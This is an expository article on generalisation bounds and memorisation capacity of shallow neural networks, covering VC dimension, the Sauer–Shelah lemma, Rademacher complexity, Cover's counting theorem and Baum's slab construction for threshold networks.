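# Generalisation bounds and memorisation limits of shallow neural networks

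## What it means to fit, to memorise and to generalise

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts them until the function's outputs match a collection of examples. A generalisation bound is a proven upper limit on the network's error on new data, computed from the number of examples and the size of the network or its weights. A memorisation limit is the largest number of examples that a network of a given size can fit whatever their labels. Classical generalisation bounds increase with a network's ability to fit any labels, so they tend to give no useful guarantee for a network large enough to memorise its training data. Many networks in use are that large.

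### The network and its errors

A shallow network has one hidden layer. It takes an input x, a list of d numbers, and feeds it to k hidden units. Unit j computes a weighted sum w_j·x + b_j and applies a fixed nonlinear function σ, the activation. The output is a weighted sum of the units' results:

f(x) = a₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + … + a_kσ(w_k·x + b_k) + c

The two activations that matter most here are the threshold, which is 1 for positive arguments and 0 otherwise, and the rectified linear unit or ReLU, which is max(0, t). The width of the network is k, the number of hidden units. Each hidden unit has d input weights, a bias and an output weight, and the output has its own bias, so the network has W = k(d+2)+1 parameters. With 100 hidden units and a 28 by 28 greyscale image as input (d = 784), W is 78,601. For a yes-or-no question, the sign of f(x) is the answer.

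The training data are N examples drawn independently from one source, each consisting of an input and a label of +1 or −1. Training error is the fraction of these examples that the classifier gets wrong. Test error is the probability that it gets a new example from the same source wrong, and the generalisation gap is test error minus training error. A classifier with zero training error is called consistent with the sample. A network that fits every training example exactly, including any mislabelled ones, is called an interpolating network, or interpolator.

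*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) sets out the trade-off behind textbook advice on how large a network to use. A very limited class of functions may contain nothing close to the truth, so it underfits. A very rich class contains too many candidates to tell apart with a finite sample. Only the second problem has a formal theory, that of uniform convergence. Uniform convergence is a guarantee that the generalisation gap is small for every function in a class at once.

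### Counting labellings

A class may contain infinitely many binary classifiers, but they can label m given points in at most 2^m ways, and often in far fewer. The growth function Π(m) is the largest number of labellings that the class can produce on any set of m points.

An interval classifier labels points on a line + inside an interval and − outside it. Schapire and Wu (2018), in *COS 511*, a set of Princeton lecture notes, give the number of ways such classifiers can label m points as Π(m) = m(m−1)/2 + m + 1. The terms count the labellings with at least two plus signs (each fixed by its leftmost and rightmost plus), those with exactly one, and the one with none. For two points, Π(m) is 4, so every labelling is possible. For three points, it is 7 out of 8, because no interval can produce plus, minus, plus.

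A class of functions shatters a set of points if it can produce every possible labelling of them. The VC dimension, named after the Soviet mathematicians Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. The class needs to shatter only one set of that size. For example, intervals on the real line have VC dimension 2.

Straight lines in the plane can produce every labelling of the three corners of a triangle, because a line can separate any corner from the other two. They cannot do this for any set of four points. If one point lies in the triangle formed by the other three, no line can give it one label and the other three the opposite. Otherwise the four points form a quadrilateral, and no line can separate one diagonal pair from the other. The VC dimension of lines in the plane is therefore 3. Sutherland (2025) proves in *Growth Functions and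 VC Dimension* that it is d+1 for hyperplanes in d dimensions.

The Sauer–Shelah lemma connects the VC dimension to the count. If the VC dimension is V, then

Π(m) ≤ C(m,0) + C(m,1) + … + C(m,V),

where C(m,i) is the number of ways to choose i points out of m, and for m ≥ V the right-hand side is at most (em/V)^V. Up to m = V the growth function doubles with each new point. After that it grows no faster than a polynomial. For intervals the lemma holds with equality, and twenty points on a line have 211 interval labellings out of 1,048,576.

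The shortest proof first shows a stronger fact, that any collection of labellings of a finite set shatters at least as many subsets as it has members. Karlin (2017), in *CSE 522*, gives a small case. The five labellings 011, 110, 101, 100 and 111 of three points shatter exactly five subsets: the empty set, each single point, and the pair made of the second and third points. The general proof is by induction, starting from a single labelling, which shatters the empty set. In a larger collection, some labellings disagree on some point p, and the label of p splits the collection into two parts. By induction, each part shatters at least as many subsets as it has members, and none of those subsets contains p. If only one part shatters a subset T, the full collection also shatters T. If both parts do, the full collection shatters both T and T with p added. The full collection therefore shatters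 at least as many subsets as the counts for the two parts added together. A class of VC dimension V shatters no set of more than V points, so it produces at most as many labellings as there are subsets of at most V points, and that number is the sum in the lemma.

The VC dimension of a class can be much larger than its number of parameters. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on deep learning theory, gives the example of the one-parameter class that labels x by the sign of sin(ax). If a = πn for an odd whole number n, the sign at x = 1/2^i depends only on the i-th binary digit of n, counting the units digit as digit zero. Since the digits after the units digit can be chosen freely, the class shatters arbitrarily many of the points 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and its VC dimension is infinite.

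### A bound for every consistent classifier

The growth function leads directly to a guarantee for networks that fit their data. With probability at least 1−δ over the draw of N examples, every classifier in the class that is consistent with them has test error at most

(2/N)(log₂ Π(2N) + log₂(2/δ)).

Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues (1989) prove this result in *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension*. They state it in terms of a probability, while Schapire and Wu use the equivalent form that solves for the error.

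Suppose some classifier in the class has test error above ε but makes no mistakes on the sample. The proof introduces a second, hypothetical sample of N examples from the same source, called the ghost sample. The classifier makes more than εN mistakes on the ghost sample on average, and it makes at least εN/2 with probability at least one half if N ≥ 2/ε (for smaller N the final bound holds trivially). The probability that such a classifier exists is therefore at most twice the probability that some classifier makes no mistakes on the real sample and at least εN/2 on the ghost sample.

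We now pair each real example with a ghost example and flip a fair coin for each pair to decide whether the two swap places. All 2N examples are drawn independently from the same source, so the swaps don't change any probability. If a fixed classifier gets both members of some pair wrong, no swap can leave the real sample free of errors. Otherwise it gets one member wrong in each of r pairs, where r is at least εN/2, and the real sample is free of errors only if all r coins put the mistakes in the ghost sample. This has probability 2^−r, which is at most 2^(−εN/2). There may be infinitely many classifiers, but they produce at most Π(2N) labellings of these 2N points, and classifiers with the same labelling make the same mistakes. Summing over the labellings gives 2Π(2N)·2^(−εN/2), and setting this equal to δ gives the bound.

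The argument holds for any labels, whether they follow a rule or contain noise. Blumer and colleagues also treat random labels explicitly and allow a small training error, with somewhat worse constants.

For intervals and δ = 0.05, the bound is 2.6 with 10 examples, 0.39 with 100, 0.053 with 1,000 and 0.0066 with 10,000. The bound is on a probability, which cannot exceed 1, so a value of 1 or more, such as 2.6, is vacuous.

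The Sauer–Shelah lemma shows where that happens for any class of VC dimension V. Ignoring the small term in δ, the guarantee drops below 1 at about 12 examples per unit of VC dimension, and below 0.1 at a little over 200. If V is at least N/2, the bound is certainly vacuous, because Π(2N) is then at least 2^(N/2).

The guarantee is weaker for classifiers that make some training errors. Karlin's version bounds the true error by the training error plus the square root of (8/N)·log₂(2Π(2N)/δ). For intervals and 1,000 examples, this square root is 0.46, compared with 0.053 for a consistent classifier. A square-root term like this is unavoidable because, if the labels are coin flips, the training error of even a single fixed classifier differs from its true error of one half by about 1/√N.

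Karlin points out that the sum over labellings in the VC bound can be a gross overestimate, because it counts near-identical labellings separately. As a worst-case statement, however, the bound is nearly the best possible. Ehrenfeucht et al. prove in *A General Lower Bound on the Number of Examples Needed for Learning* that a learner that must succeed on every source needs on the order of (1/ε)ln(1/δ) + V/ε examples to reach error ε. The upper bound for consistent learners is larger only by a factor of ln(1/ε) on the second term. The lower bound concerns the hardest source for the class, which may be nothing like a given set of photographs or medical records.

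### Rademacher complexity

The growth function takes its maximum over all conceivable inputs. Rademacher complexity looks at the inputs one actually has. Take the sample x₁, …, x_N, discard the labels, and replace them with fair coin flips s₁, …, s_N, each +1 or −1. The empirical Rademacher complexity of a class H is

R(H) = average over s of the maximum over h in H of (1/N)(s₁h(x₁) + … + s_Nh(x_N)).

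For classifiers with outputs ±1, the quantity being maximised equals 1 minus twice the fraction of coin flips that h gets wrong. Strictly, the definition uses a supremum, but this equals the maximum because a finite sample has only finitely many labellings. A class with a single member has complexity 0. If the best member matches 60% of the flips on average, the complexity is 0.2, and a class that can match every sequence of flips has complexity 1.

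Bartlett and Mendelson (2002), in *Rademacher and Gaussian Complexities*, prove that with probability at least 1−δ every classifier in the class satisfies

test error ≤ training error + R(H) + √(ln(1/δ)/(2N)),

where R(H) is here the average over samples. Using the value on the one sample at hand costs a further term of order 1/√N. Their own definition carries a factor of 2 and an absolute value, so a class that fits everything scores 2 on their scale, and their theorem halves it again. For networks the absolute value makes no difference, since reversing the signs of the output weights and bias reverses every label.

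They also point out that one sample and one sequence of coin flips are enough to estimate the complexity. With 10,000 examples, the chance that such an estimate is off by more than 0.04 is below one in a thousand. The difficult step is finding the best member of the class for those flips. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) calls the exact calculation infeasible for modern networks and instead uses an empirical measure of how well a network fits random labels.

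Sutherland shows that the growth function bounds the Rademacher complexity, with R(H) at most √(2 ln Π(N)/N). For intervals and 1,000 examples this gives 0.16, and the resulting guarantee for a consistent classifier is 0.20. That is weaker than the 0.053 above because the Rademacher bound also covers classifiers that make training errors.

### Three meanings of "can fit N examples"

Statements that a network can fit N examples may answer quite different questions, and the literature uses "capacity" for several of them.

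| Quantity | Which points | Which labels |
|---|---|---|
| VC dimension | some set of N points | all 2^N labellings |
| Memorisation capacity | every set of N points in general position | all 2^N labellings |
| Storage capacity | random points, in the limit of many inputs | a random labelling, with probability close to 1 |

Points are in general position if they have no accidental alignments, for example if no d+1 of them lie on one hyperplane. Each quantity is the largest N for which the network can do what its row describes.

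Memorisation capacity is at most the VC dimension, as Vershynin (2020) observes in *Memory capacity of neural networks with threshold and ReLU activations* and Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie (2018) observe in *Small ReLU networks are powerful memorizers*. If a network can fit every labelling of every set of N points in general position, it shatters each such set, so its VC dimension is at least N. Any upper bound on a network's VC dimension is therefore also an upper bound on its memorisation capacity.

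The VC dimension of a class can be far larger than its memorisation capacity. The sine class has infinite VC dimension, yet it cannot shatter the points 1, 2, 3 and 4. The labels +, +, −, + require an angle a with sin a and sin 2a positive, so a lies between 0 and π/2, up to full turns. They also require sin 3a to be negative or zero, so a is at least π/3, but then sin 4a is negative. Distinct points on a line are in general position, so the memorisation capacity of the class is at most 3. Networks show milder versions of this effect. Vershynin quotes a 1989 remark by Mitchison and Durbin that the capacity of a multilayer network, unlike that of a single threshold unit, can vary between sets of inputs even when all of them are in general position.

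Authors also disagree about what "every" should cover. Yun and colleagues require a fit for all sets of distinct points, as does *Memorization capacity of deep ReLU neural networks characterized by width and depth* (2026), while Vershynin restricts the points to unit vectors separated by some minimum distance. The choice affects the answer a good deal because distinct points may all lie on one line, and on such data a network with a thousand inputs can do no more than a network with one.

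Most results on storage capacity concern random inputs of very high dimension and are given as a ratio of examples to input dimensions. For instance, *Fixed width treelike neural networks capacity analysis* (2024) derives an upper limit of about 3.11 random examples per input dimension for a treelike network with four ReLU units, where each unit sees its own block of the input. Storage capacity can exceed the VC dimension V, because the network only has to fit a typical labelling rather than every one, but not by much. If a network fits a random labelling of N random points at least half the time, then on some set of N points it produces at least half of all 2^N labellings, which the Sauer–Shelah lemma allows only if N ≤ 2V+1.

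### When a class can fit everything

These definitions show why the classical guarantees become vacuous when a class can memorise the sample, that is, fit every labelling of x₁, …, x_N.

For every sequence of coin flips s, some h in the class has h(x_i) = s_i for all i, so the maximum in R(H) is (1/N)(1 + … + 1) = 1.

Hence R(H) = 1, and the bound on test error is at least 0 + 1, which is vacuous.

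The growth-function bound is also vacuous, because a class that shatters N points has Π(2N) ≥ 2^N, which puts the bound for consistent classifiers above 2. The capacities differ, however, in what they imply about the Rademacher bound. If N is at most the memorisation capacity, the bound is vacuous on every sample in general position. If N is only below the VC dimension, the class may be unable to shatter the given sample, and the Rademacher complexity may still be well below 1. If N is below the storage capacity, the complexity is close to 1 for random inputs, because the few labellings that the class cannot realise hardly change the average.

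A network can have a small test error even when its bound is vacuous. Consider the class of all finite unions of intervals on a line, which shatters any finite set of points, and suppose that the true rule is a single interval. One learner always returns the consistent union with the fewest intervals. The true interval is consistent with the training data, so this learner never returns more than one interval. The guarantee for single intervals therefore applies to it, and after 1,000 examples its test error is at most 5.3% with 95% confidence. Another learner places a tiny interval around each positive training point and labels everything else negative. It also fits the training data perfectly, but it is wrong on almost every new positive point. A bound for the whole class has to hold for both learners, so it cannot be smaller than the error of the worse one.

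Blumer and colleagues build a general theory on a similar preference for simple hypotheses. Convex polygons have infinite VC dimension, so no learner can learn all of them from a fixed number of examples, but an efficient learner exists if the sample may grow with the number of edges of the true polygon. For some models, a uniform bound fails even when it covers only the functions that the learner is likely to return.

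The opposite mistake is to conclude from a perfect fit that the class can fit every labelling. A line that separates 1,000 labelled points in the plane has fitted only one labelling of them. By the Sauer–Shelah lemma, lines can produce at most about 167 million of the 2^1000 possible labellings, and the bound for consistent classifiers puts the line's test error at 7.1% or less with 95% confidence. The perfect fit is good evidence of low test error here because lines cannot produce the vast majority of the other labellings.

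Experiments on image data have produced perfect fits to coin-flip labels. By Bartlett and Mendelson's estimate, one such fit on a large sample puts the Rademacher complexity close to 1. A failure to fit the labels is harder to interpret, because a network that fits them may exist even if training never finds it.

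## A single threshold neuron

A threshold neuron with d inputs outputs +1 if its weighted sum w·x + b is positive and −1 otherwise, so it labels an input by which side of the hyperplane w·x + b = 0 it lies on. Physicists call this network a perceptron. It has no hidden layer and d+1 parameters, the d weights and the bias b. Its VC dimension, memorisation capacity and storage capacity are all known exactly, and there is a precise theory of its error on new data when another threshold neuron supplies the labels.

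### Why d+1 points and no more

Kakade, in *Growth Functions and the VC dimension*, proves in two steps that the VC dimension is d+1. The lower bound needs one set of d+1 points that the neuron shatters. Take the origin and the d unit vectors, where e_i has a 1 in place i and 0 elsewhere. To give the origin the label y₀ and each e_i the label y_i, set b = y₀ and w_i = y_i − y₀. The weighted sum is then y₀ at the origin and w_i + b = y_i at e_i, so the neuron can produce every labelling of these points.

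The upper bound rests on Radon's lemma, which states that any d+2 points split into two groups whose convex hulls overlap. To find the split, we look for numbers λ₁, …, λ_{d+2}, not all zero, such that

λ₁x₁ + … + λ_{d+2}x_{d+2} = 0 and λ₁ + … + λ_{d+2} = 0.

These are d+1 equations in d+2 unknowns, so a nonzero solution exists. Suppose a neuron outputs + at the points with positive λ and − at all the others. Multiplying its weighted sum at each x_i by λ_i and adding the results gives a positive total, because no term is negative and the terms with positive λ are strictly positive. But the total is also w·(λ₁x₁ + … + λ_{d+2}x_{d+2}) + b(λ₁ + … + λ_{d+2}), which is zero. So no neuron can produce this labelling. For the four corners of a square, this labelling assigns + to one diagonal pair and − to the other.

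### Counting the labellings

The information theorist Thomas Cover popularised an exact count of the labellings that a hyperplane can produce in *Geometrical and Statistical Properties of Systems of Linear Inequalities* (1965). The argument is much older, and Cover's *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units* (1964) traces it to the Swiss geometer Ludwig Schläfli.

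Let L(N, n) be the number of labellings of N points in general position that a neuron with n free weights can produce, counting the bias as a weight, so that n = d+1. Add one more point. Every labelling of the old points extends to the new point in at least one way. It extends in both ways exactly when some separating hyperplane passes through the new point, because a tiny shift then puts that point on either side. Forcing the hyperplane through a given point uses up one free weight, so L(N, n−1) labellings have this property. Hence

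L(N+1, n) = L(N, n) + L(N, n−1).

A single point has two labellings, and Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, unrolls the recursion from there. It has the form of Pascal's triangle, and its solution is

L(N, d+1) = 2[C(N−1, 0) + C(N−1, 1) + … + C(N−1, d)].

Dividing the number of possible labellings of N points in general position by 2^N gives the probability that N−1 tosses of a fair coin produce at most d heads. For N ≤ d+1 this probability is 1, so the neuron can fit every labelling of every set of d+1 points in general position, and its memorisation capacity equals its VC dimension. At N = d+2 the only outcome with more than d heads is d+1 heads in a row, so exactly two labellings are impossible, the one from Radon's lemma and its opposite. At N = 2(d+1) there are 2d+1 tosses, so either the number of heads or the number of tails is at most d, but not both. By symmetry,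 exactly half of all labellings are possible.

Cover also treats random points with random labels that arrive one at a time. The number of points a neuron can fit before its first failure has the same distribution as the number of fair-coin tosses needed to get d+1 heads, with mean 2(d+1) and standard deviation √(2(d+1)). Cover therefore proposed two patterns per weight as the neuron's natural capacity, which confirmed Koford's earlier conjecture.

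With d = 100 inputs, the neuron can produce every labelling of 101 points and all but two labellings of 102. The share of labellings it can produce is 99.3% at 170 points, 50% at 202 and 0.7% at 240. At 1,000 points it is about 10^−161. The fall from 99.3% to 0.7% becomes sharper as d increases, taking place within about 20% of the midpoint for d = 100 and within 2% for d = 10,000.

The exact count is also much smaller than the Sauer–Shelah limit. Lines can produce 999,002 labellings of 1,000 points in the plane, while the limit is about 167 million. Using the exact count lowers the upper bound on the error rate of a line that separates 1,000 labelled points from 7.1% to 5.5%.

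### Gardner's calculation

The physicist Elizabeth Gardner found the threshold of two examples per input by a different method. *Statistical Physics of Feedforward Neural Networks* (Urbanczik, 2002) gives the full derivation. Let V be the probability that a random weight vector on the unit sphere fits N given random labels. Averaged over samples, V is exactly 2^−N for every N, because a fixed neuron matches each random label with probability 1/2. V is zero for almost every sample once N is well above 2d, but the average doesn't show this threshold because rare samples have a very large V.

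Gardner therefore worked with the average of ln V, which reflects the typical sample. This average is hard to calculate directly, but the average of V^n is tractable when n is a whole number, because V^n is the probability that n independent copies of the neuron all fit the same data. In the replica method, one derives a formula for whole n and then extends it to n close to 0, where V^n is approximately 1 + n ln V. The resulting average of ln V, divided by d, stays finite while N/d is below 2 and goes to minus infinity at 2. As N/d increases, two randomly chosen neurons that fit the data also become more alike, and at 2 their weight vectors point in the same direction.

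The replica method assumes, without proof, that a formula for whole numbers extends to all numbers, but for this neuron Cover's count confirms the answer. The method also applies where no exact count exists, such as to networks with hidden units or to a neuron whose weights must all be +1 or −1. There are only 2^d such weight vectors, and each fits N random labels with probability 2^−N, so the neuron's capacity cannot exceed one example per input. The replica calculation gives 0.83, and Urbanczik reports good agreement with simulations.

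### What the bounds give for 100 inputs

The growth-function bound for consistent classifiers depends on the class only through Π(2N). Cover's formula gives Π(2N) exactly, because it counts the achievable labellings of points in general position, and no other arrangement of points has more. We use d = 100 and δ = 0.05 as an example.

With 1,000 examples, log₂ Π(2N) is 569 and the bound is 1.15, which is vacuous. The bound drops below 1 at about 1,200 examples, six times the storage capacity, and reaches 18.2% at 10,000 examples, where log₂ Π(2N) is 905. Between 240 and 1,200 examples, the neuron has almost no chance of fitting random labels, so a perfect fit is strong evidence that the labels follow a rule, but the bound gives no guarantee.

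Rademacher complexity doesn't close this gap. *Rademacher complexity and spin glasses* (Abbara, Aubin and colleagues, 2019) shows that for random Gaussian inputs in high dimension it stays at 1 up to N = 2d and then falls in proportion to √(d/N). One of the paper's arguments uses Hebb's rule, which sets the weight vector to the sum of the training input vectors, each multiplied by its label. With coin-flip labels, d = 100 inputs and N = 10,000 examples, this neuron matches about 54% of the labels. The Rademacher complexity is therefore at least 0.08, so a guarantee that adds it to the training error cannot be better than 8%, even if the complexity is calculated exactly.

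### Learning from another neuron

Physicists usually study generalisation in a teacher–student setting. The inputs are independent Gaussian numbers, a teacher neuron with a random weight vector labels them, and a student neuron learns from the labelled examples. Neither neuron has a bias. The student's test error is the angle between the two weight vectors divided by π, because the neurons disagree exactly on the inputs between their hyperplanes.

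The Gibbs learner picks its student at random from all the neurons that fit the training data. *Estimating Average-Case Learning Curves Using Bayesian, Statistical Physics and VC Dimension Methods*, by Haussler, Kearns and colleagues, gives the learner's error as 0.62·d/N when N is much larger than d. *Finite size scaling of the bayesian perceptron*, by Buhot, Torres Moreno and Gordon, quotes the constant as 0.625. It gives 0.5005 for the neuron whose hyperplane lies as far as possible from the nearest training points, and 0.442 for the Bayes rule, which takes a majority vote over all the neurons that fit the data and has the lowest possible average error. These constants rely on methods from statistical physics. For the Bayes rule, Buhot and colleagues also trained neurons of finite size and found that the errors extrapolated to large d agreed with the theory.

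With 10,000 examples and 100 inputs, the Gibbs learner's error is about 0.6%, or one twenty-ninth of the 18.2% bound.

Haussler and colleagues also bound the student's error without assuming Gaussian inputs. Suppose the teacher is drawn from any probability distribution over neurons, and the student is drawn from the same distribution restricted to the neurons that fit the data. Let p be the probability that the next label is +, given the labels so far. Teacher and student are two independent draws, so they disagree with probability 2p(1−p). The next label carries H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂(1−p) bits of information, and 2p(1−p) is never more than H(p)/2. Over N examples the labels carry at most log₂ L(N, d+1) bits, because there are at most L(N, d+1) possible labellings. The student therefore makes at most ½ log₂ L(N, d+1) mistakes on average. For 100 inputs and 10,000 examples this is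 402 mistakes, or 4.0%. A more refined argument improves the limit on the error rate to 2V/N for the Gibbs learner and V/N for the Bayes rule, where V is the VC dimension.

| Error with d = 100 | N = 1,000 | N = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Bound for every consistent neuron, any source (95% confidence) | 1.15 (vacuous) | 18.2% |
| Bound for a random consistent neuron, any inputs (average) | 20% | 2.0% |
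| Random consistent neuron, Gaussian inputs | about 6% | 0.62% |
| Bayes rule, Gaussian inputs | about 4% | 0.44% |

### Where the gap comes from

Haussler, Kearns and Schapire (1994), in *Bounds on the Sample Complexity of Bayesian Learning Using Information Theory*, attribute the pessimism of VC bounds to three assumptions: the teacher is the hardest one in the class, the inputs come from the hardest distribution, and the learner returns the worst classifier that fits the data. Each inequality in the proof also loosens the bound. An explicit bad case for 100 inputs and 10,000 examples helps separate the effect of the worst-case assumptions from that of the loose inequalities.

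Place 2,700 points on the curve (t, t², …, t^100), let the source draw them with equal probability, and let the teacher label all of them −. After 10,000 draws, about 66 of the points have never appeared, and with probability 0.98 there are at least 50 such points. Choose 50 of them, at t₁, …, t₅₀, and consider the polynomial

c − (t − t₁)²(t − t₂)²…(t − t₅₀)²

for a very small positive c. It is positive at the 50 chosen points and negative at all the others. Since its degree is 100, it is a weighted sum of the coordinates t, t², …, t^100 plus a constant, so a threshold neuron can compute it. This neuron fits all 10,000 examples and is wrong on 50 of the 2,700 points, which is a test error of 1.9%. A guarantee that covers every consistent neuron on every source therefore cannot be below 1.9%, and at most a factor of ten in the 18.2% is slack in the proof.

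Other sources give much lower errors, even for the worst consistent neuron. Cover calls a new point ambiguous if two neurons that fit the training data disagree about it. At any other point all the consistent neurons agree with the teacher, so none of them can have an error larger than the share of ambiguous points. Cover proves that if the points are in general position and every labelling that a neuron can produce is equally likely, this share is L(N, d)/L(N, d+1). For 100 inputs it is 89% at 202 examples, 11% at 1,000 and 1.0% at 10,000. Urbanczik notes that with Gaussian inputs and a teacher neuron, the errors of the worst and the typical consistent neuron both fall like d/N, and only the constants differ. Engel and Van den Broeck (1993), in *Systems that can learn from examples*, calculated the error of the worst one with the replica method and compared it with the VC bound.

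The VC rate is nearly the best possible for a learner that must cope with any source. Ehrenfeucht et al. proved that such a learner needs on the order of V/ε examples to reach error ε. For the neuron, the Bayes rule has the lowest average error over teachers, so for every learner some teacher makes the error at least about 0.44·d/N on Gaussian inputs. This is within a factor of about two of V/N, the upper bound on the Bayes rule's average error for any inputs. Some consistent classifiers do have an error that includes the extra logarithm in their bound. In the example with 2,700 points, the bad neuron's error is about d/(2N) times the logarithm of 2,700/50.

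For a particular source, though, even the form of the curve can differ. In *Rigorous Learning Curve Bounds from Statistical Mechanics*, Haussler, Kearns and colleagues study neurons without a bias whose weights are all +1 or −1, with inputs that are equally likely to point in any direction. A student that differs from the teacher in j weights has error arccos(1 − 2j/d)/π, and there are C(d, j) such students. Each one fits N examples with probability (1 − error)^N, so adding these probabilities gives the expected number of wrong students that fit the data. For 100 inputs and 200 examples, this number is about 0.00025, so the teacher is almost certainly the only neuron that fits the data, in which case the test error is zero. A standard bound that uses only the number of possible neurons, ln(2^d/δ)/N, allows an error of up to 36% for the same data. For large d, Haussler and colleagues prove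 that the error of every consistent student reaches zero once N exceeds about 1.45d.

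## One hidden layer of threshold units

A threshold neuron with 100 inputs can fit every labelling of 101 points in general position. A shallow network that feeds the outputs of k such neurons into one more threshold neuron can fit every labelling of about k times as many points. With d inputs, the network has W = k(d+2)+1 parameters and a memorisation capacity of exactly kd+1. Its VC dimension can be larger by a factor that grows like log k.

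### Isolating points between parallel hyperplanes

Eric Baum's construction in *On the capabilities of multilayer perceptrons* (1988) fits any binary labelling of N points in general position in d dimensions with N/d hidden units, rounded up.

1. Take the rarer of the two labels, say +. At most N/2 points have it. Divide these points into groups of d.
2. Pass a hyperplane through the d points of a group. Because the points are in general position, no other point lies on it.
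3. Shift the hyperplane slightly to either side. The two parallel copies enclose a thin slab that contains the d points of the group and no others.
4. Give each copy a hidden unit, both facing the same way. One unit outputs 1 inside the slab and beyond it, and the other outputs 1 only beyond it. With output weights +1 and −1, the pair adds 1 to the total inside the slab and 0 everywhere else.
5. Output + if the total over all slabs is above 1/2.

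If the last group has fewer than d points, some hyperplane through it still misses all the other points. Each pair of units accounts for 2d points, d with the rarer label and d with the other, so this construction uses ⌈N/d⌉ units whenever that number is even. If it is odd, one unit can fit d points that form a face of the convex hull of the data. All the other points lie on one side of the hyperplane through these d points, so tilting it slightly lets the unit output 1 at any chosen subset of the d points and 0 at every other point. Pairs of units then fit the remaining points with slabs, as before.

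The construction also works for kd+1 points. If k is even, the rarer label occurs at most kd/2 times, and k/2 slabs can cover that many points. If k is odd, the single unit first removes d points, and the same count applies to the remaining (k−1)d+1.

A network with k hidden units cannot memorise every set of kd+2 points. If the points lie along the curve (t, t², …, t^d) and their labels alternate, the network's output must change kd+1 times along the curve. A hyperplane meets this curve at most d times, so the outputs of the hidden units change at no more than kd places, and the network's output can change only at those places. The memorisation capacity is therefore exactly kd+1. Kowalczyk's *Counting function theorem for multi-layer networks* cites a 1992 paper by Akito Sakurai for this result.

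For points on one line, k units can fit an alternating labelling of at most k+1 points, because each hyperplane crosses the line once. Binary inputs also have many alignments, but random ones cause little difficulty when the input dimension d is large enough. *What Size Net Gives Valid Generalization?* (Baum and Haussler, 1989) shows that about 2m/d hidden units almost certainly suffice for every labelling of m random vectors with d entries of +1 or −1, if d is very large and m is below 2^(d/3). The proof assumes that d is above e^10, or about 22,000.

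A network built from slabs generalises very badly. Suppose that d = k = 100 and that 5,000 of 10,000 examples are positive, so the network has 50 slabs. Suppose also that the examples are grouped in the order they arrived. Each slab excludes the 4,900 positive examples outside its group, so a new positive example falls inside only if it is closer to the slab's hyperplane than all of them. It is no more likely than any of them to be the closest, so this happens with probability at most 1/4,901. The 50 slabs together contain at most about 1% of new positive examples, and the network labels the rest negative. This holds even if the labels follow a simple rule that the same network could have represented.

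### Multiplying the counts

Baum and Haussler bound the VC dimension by going through the units in order and counting the labellings that each can produce. A hidden unit is a threshold neuron with d+1 parameters, so by the Sauer–Shelah lemma it can label m points in at most (em/(d+1))^(d+1) ways. Once all k hidden units have labelled the points, the output unit receives m points in k dimensions. It can label these in at most (em/(k+1))^(k+1) ways. Multiplying over all the units gives

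Π(m) ≤ (em/(d+1))^(k(d+1)) · (em/(k+1))^(k+1) ≤ ((k+1)em/W)^W.

The second inequality holds because, for a fixed total W, the product is largest when every unit has the same number of parameters. At m = 2W log₂(e(k+1)) the right-hand side is smaller than 2^m, so the network cannot shatter m points. Its VC dimension is therefore below

2W log₂(e(k+1)).

The argument works for threshold networks of any depth if k+1 is replaced by the total number of units. According to Maass's *Neural Nets with Superlinear VC-Dimension* (1994), Cover had already found an upper bound of order W log W in the 1960s.

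The proof relies on each unit having only two possible outputs. Without this restriction, the VC dimension can be infinite even for a small network. Anthony and Bartlett (2009), in *Neural Network Learning*, take the usual smooth version of the threshold, 1/(1+e^−x), and add a tiny ripple, c·x³·e^(−x²)·sin x. For small c the curve still rises steadily from 0 to 1 and looks almost identical to the original, but a network with two of these hidden units has infinite VC dimension. The smooth parts of the two units cancel, leaving a function with the sign of sin(ax), the example from the first section. Lower bounds still carry over from thresholds to smooth units, because a smooth unit with very large weights behaves almost exactly like a threshold.

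### A network with 100 inputs and 100 hidden units

For d = k = 100 the network has 10,201 parameters and 101 units. Baum's construction fits every labelling of 10,000 points in general position, and the upper bound on the VC dimension is 165,275. Part of the difference comes from the Sauer–Shelah estimate used in the upper bound. Each unit has 101 parameters, so we can replace this estimate with Cover's exact count and solve for the largest m with m ≤ 101·log₂ L(m, 101). This lowers the upper bound to about 117,000.

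The same product bounds the test error of networks that fit their training data. At 10,000 examples the bound is 18, which is uninformative because the error cannot exceed 1. With 95% confidence, the bound drops below 1 at about 280,000 examples, 28 times the memorisation capacity, and below 0.1 at about 3.5 million.

Baum and Haussler's own theorem needs even more examples, about 34 million, to guarantee an error of at most 10%, although it allows the network to get 5% of them wrong. They call its constant an overestimate and suggest that the right number is roughly W divided by the target error, which is about 100,000 here. That agrees with the engineer Bernard Widrow's rule of thumb of ten times as many examples as weights for 90% accuracy. Baum and Haussler also prove that with fewer than about 3,100 examples, every learning algorithm has at least a 1% chance of ending with an error above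 10% on some source that some setting of the weights classifies without errors.

Their theorem also covers learners that remove connections during training. If only E of the original E′ connections keep non-zero weights, the required sample size is proportional to E and depends on E′ only logarithmically. A large network that is pruned to a small one during training therefore has a guarantee close to that of a network that was small from the start. This does not help the slab network for 10,000 examples, because it uses nearly all its weights.

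### Lower bounds with a logarithm

The slab construction shows that the VC dimension is at least 2⌊k/2⌋d, or 10,000 in the example. Anthony and Bartlett give a lower bound of kd+1 that holds even for binary inputs, provided that k is not exponentially large in d. They choose k corners of the cube {0,1}^d, any two of which differ in at least three coordinates. The d neighbours of each corner lie on a common hyperplane, and these hyperplanes do not meet inside the cube. Tilting one hyperplane changes the labels of its d points without affecting the others.

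Both bounds are about one point per parameter. A single threshold neuron has a VC dimension of exactly W, and many researchers expected the VC dimension of threshold networks to grow at the same rate. Maass disproved this for networks with two or more hidden layers by showing that one weight can contribute many points.

In Maass's network, every input consists of three blocks, each with a single 1 in it. The 1 is at position p in the first block and position q in the second, where p and q run from 1 to n. The third block has log₂ n places, and the position of its 1 selects one bit. The 1 at position q switches on only the weight attached to q, so a hidden unit can compare p with that weight, and a pair of units can detect whether the two are equal. The weight is a whole number between 1 and n, so it encodes log₂ n bits, and the second hidden layer reads out the bit that the third block selects.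 The network shatters all n² log₂ n of these inputs with at most 17n² connections. The inputs outnumber the connections only in very large networks, from n = 2^17, or 131,072, onwards.

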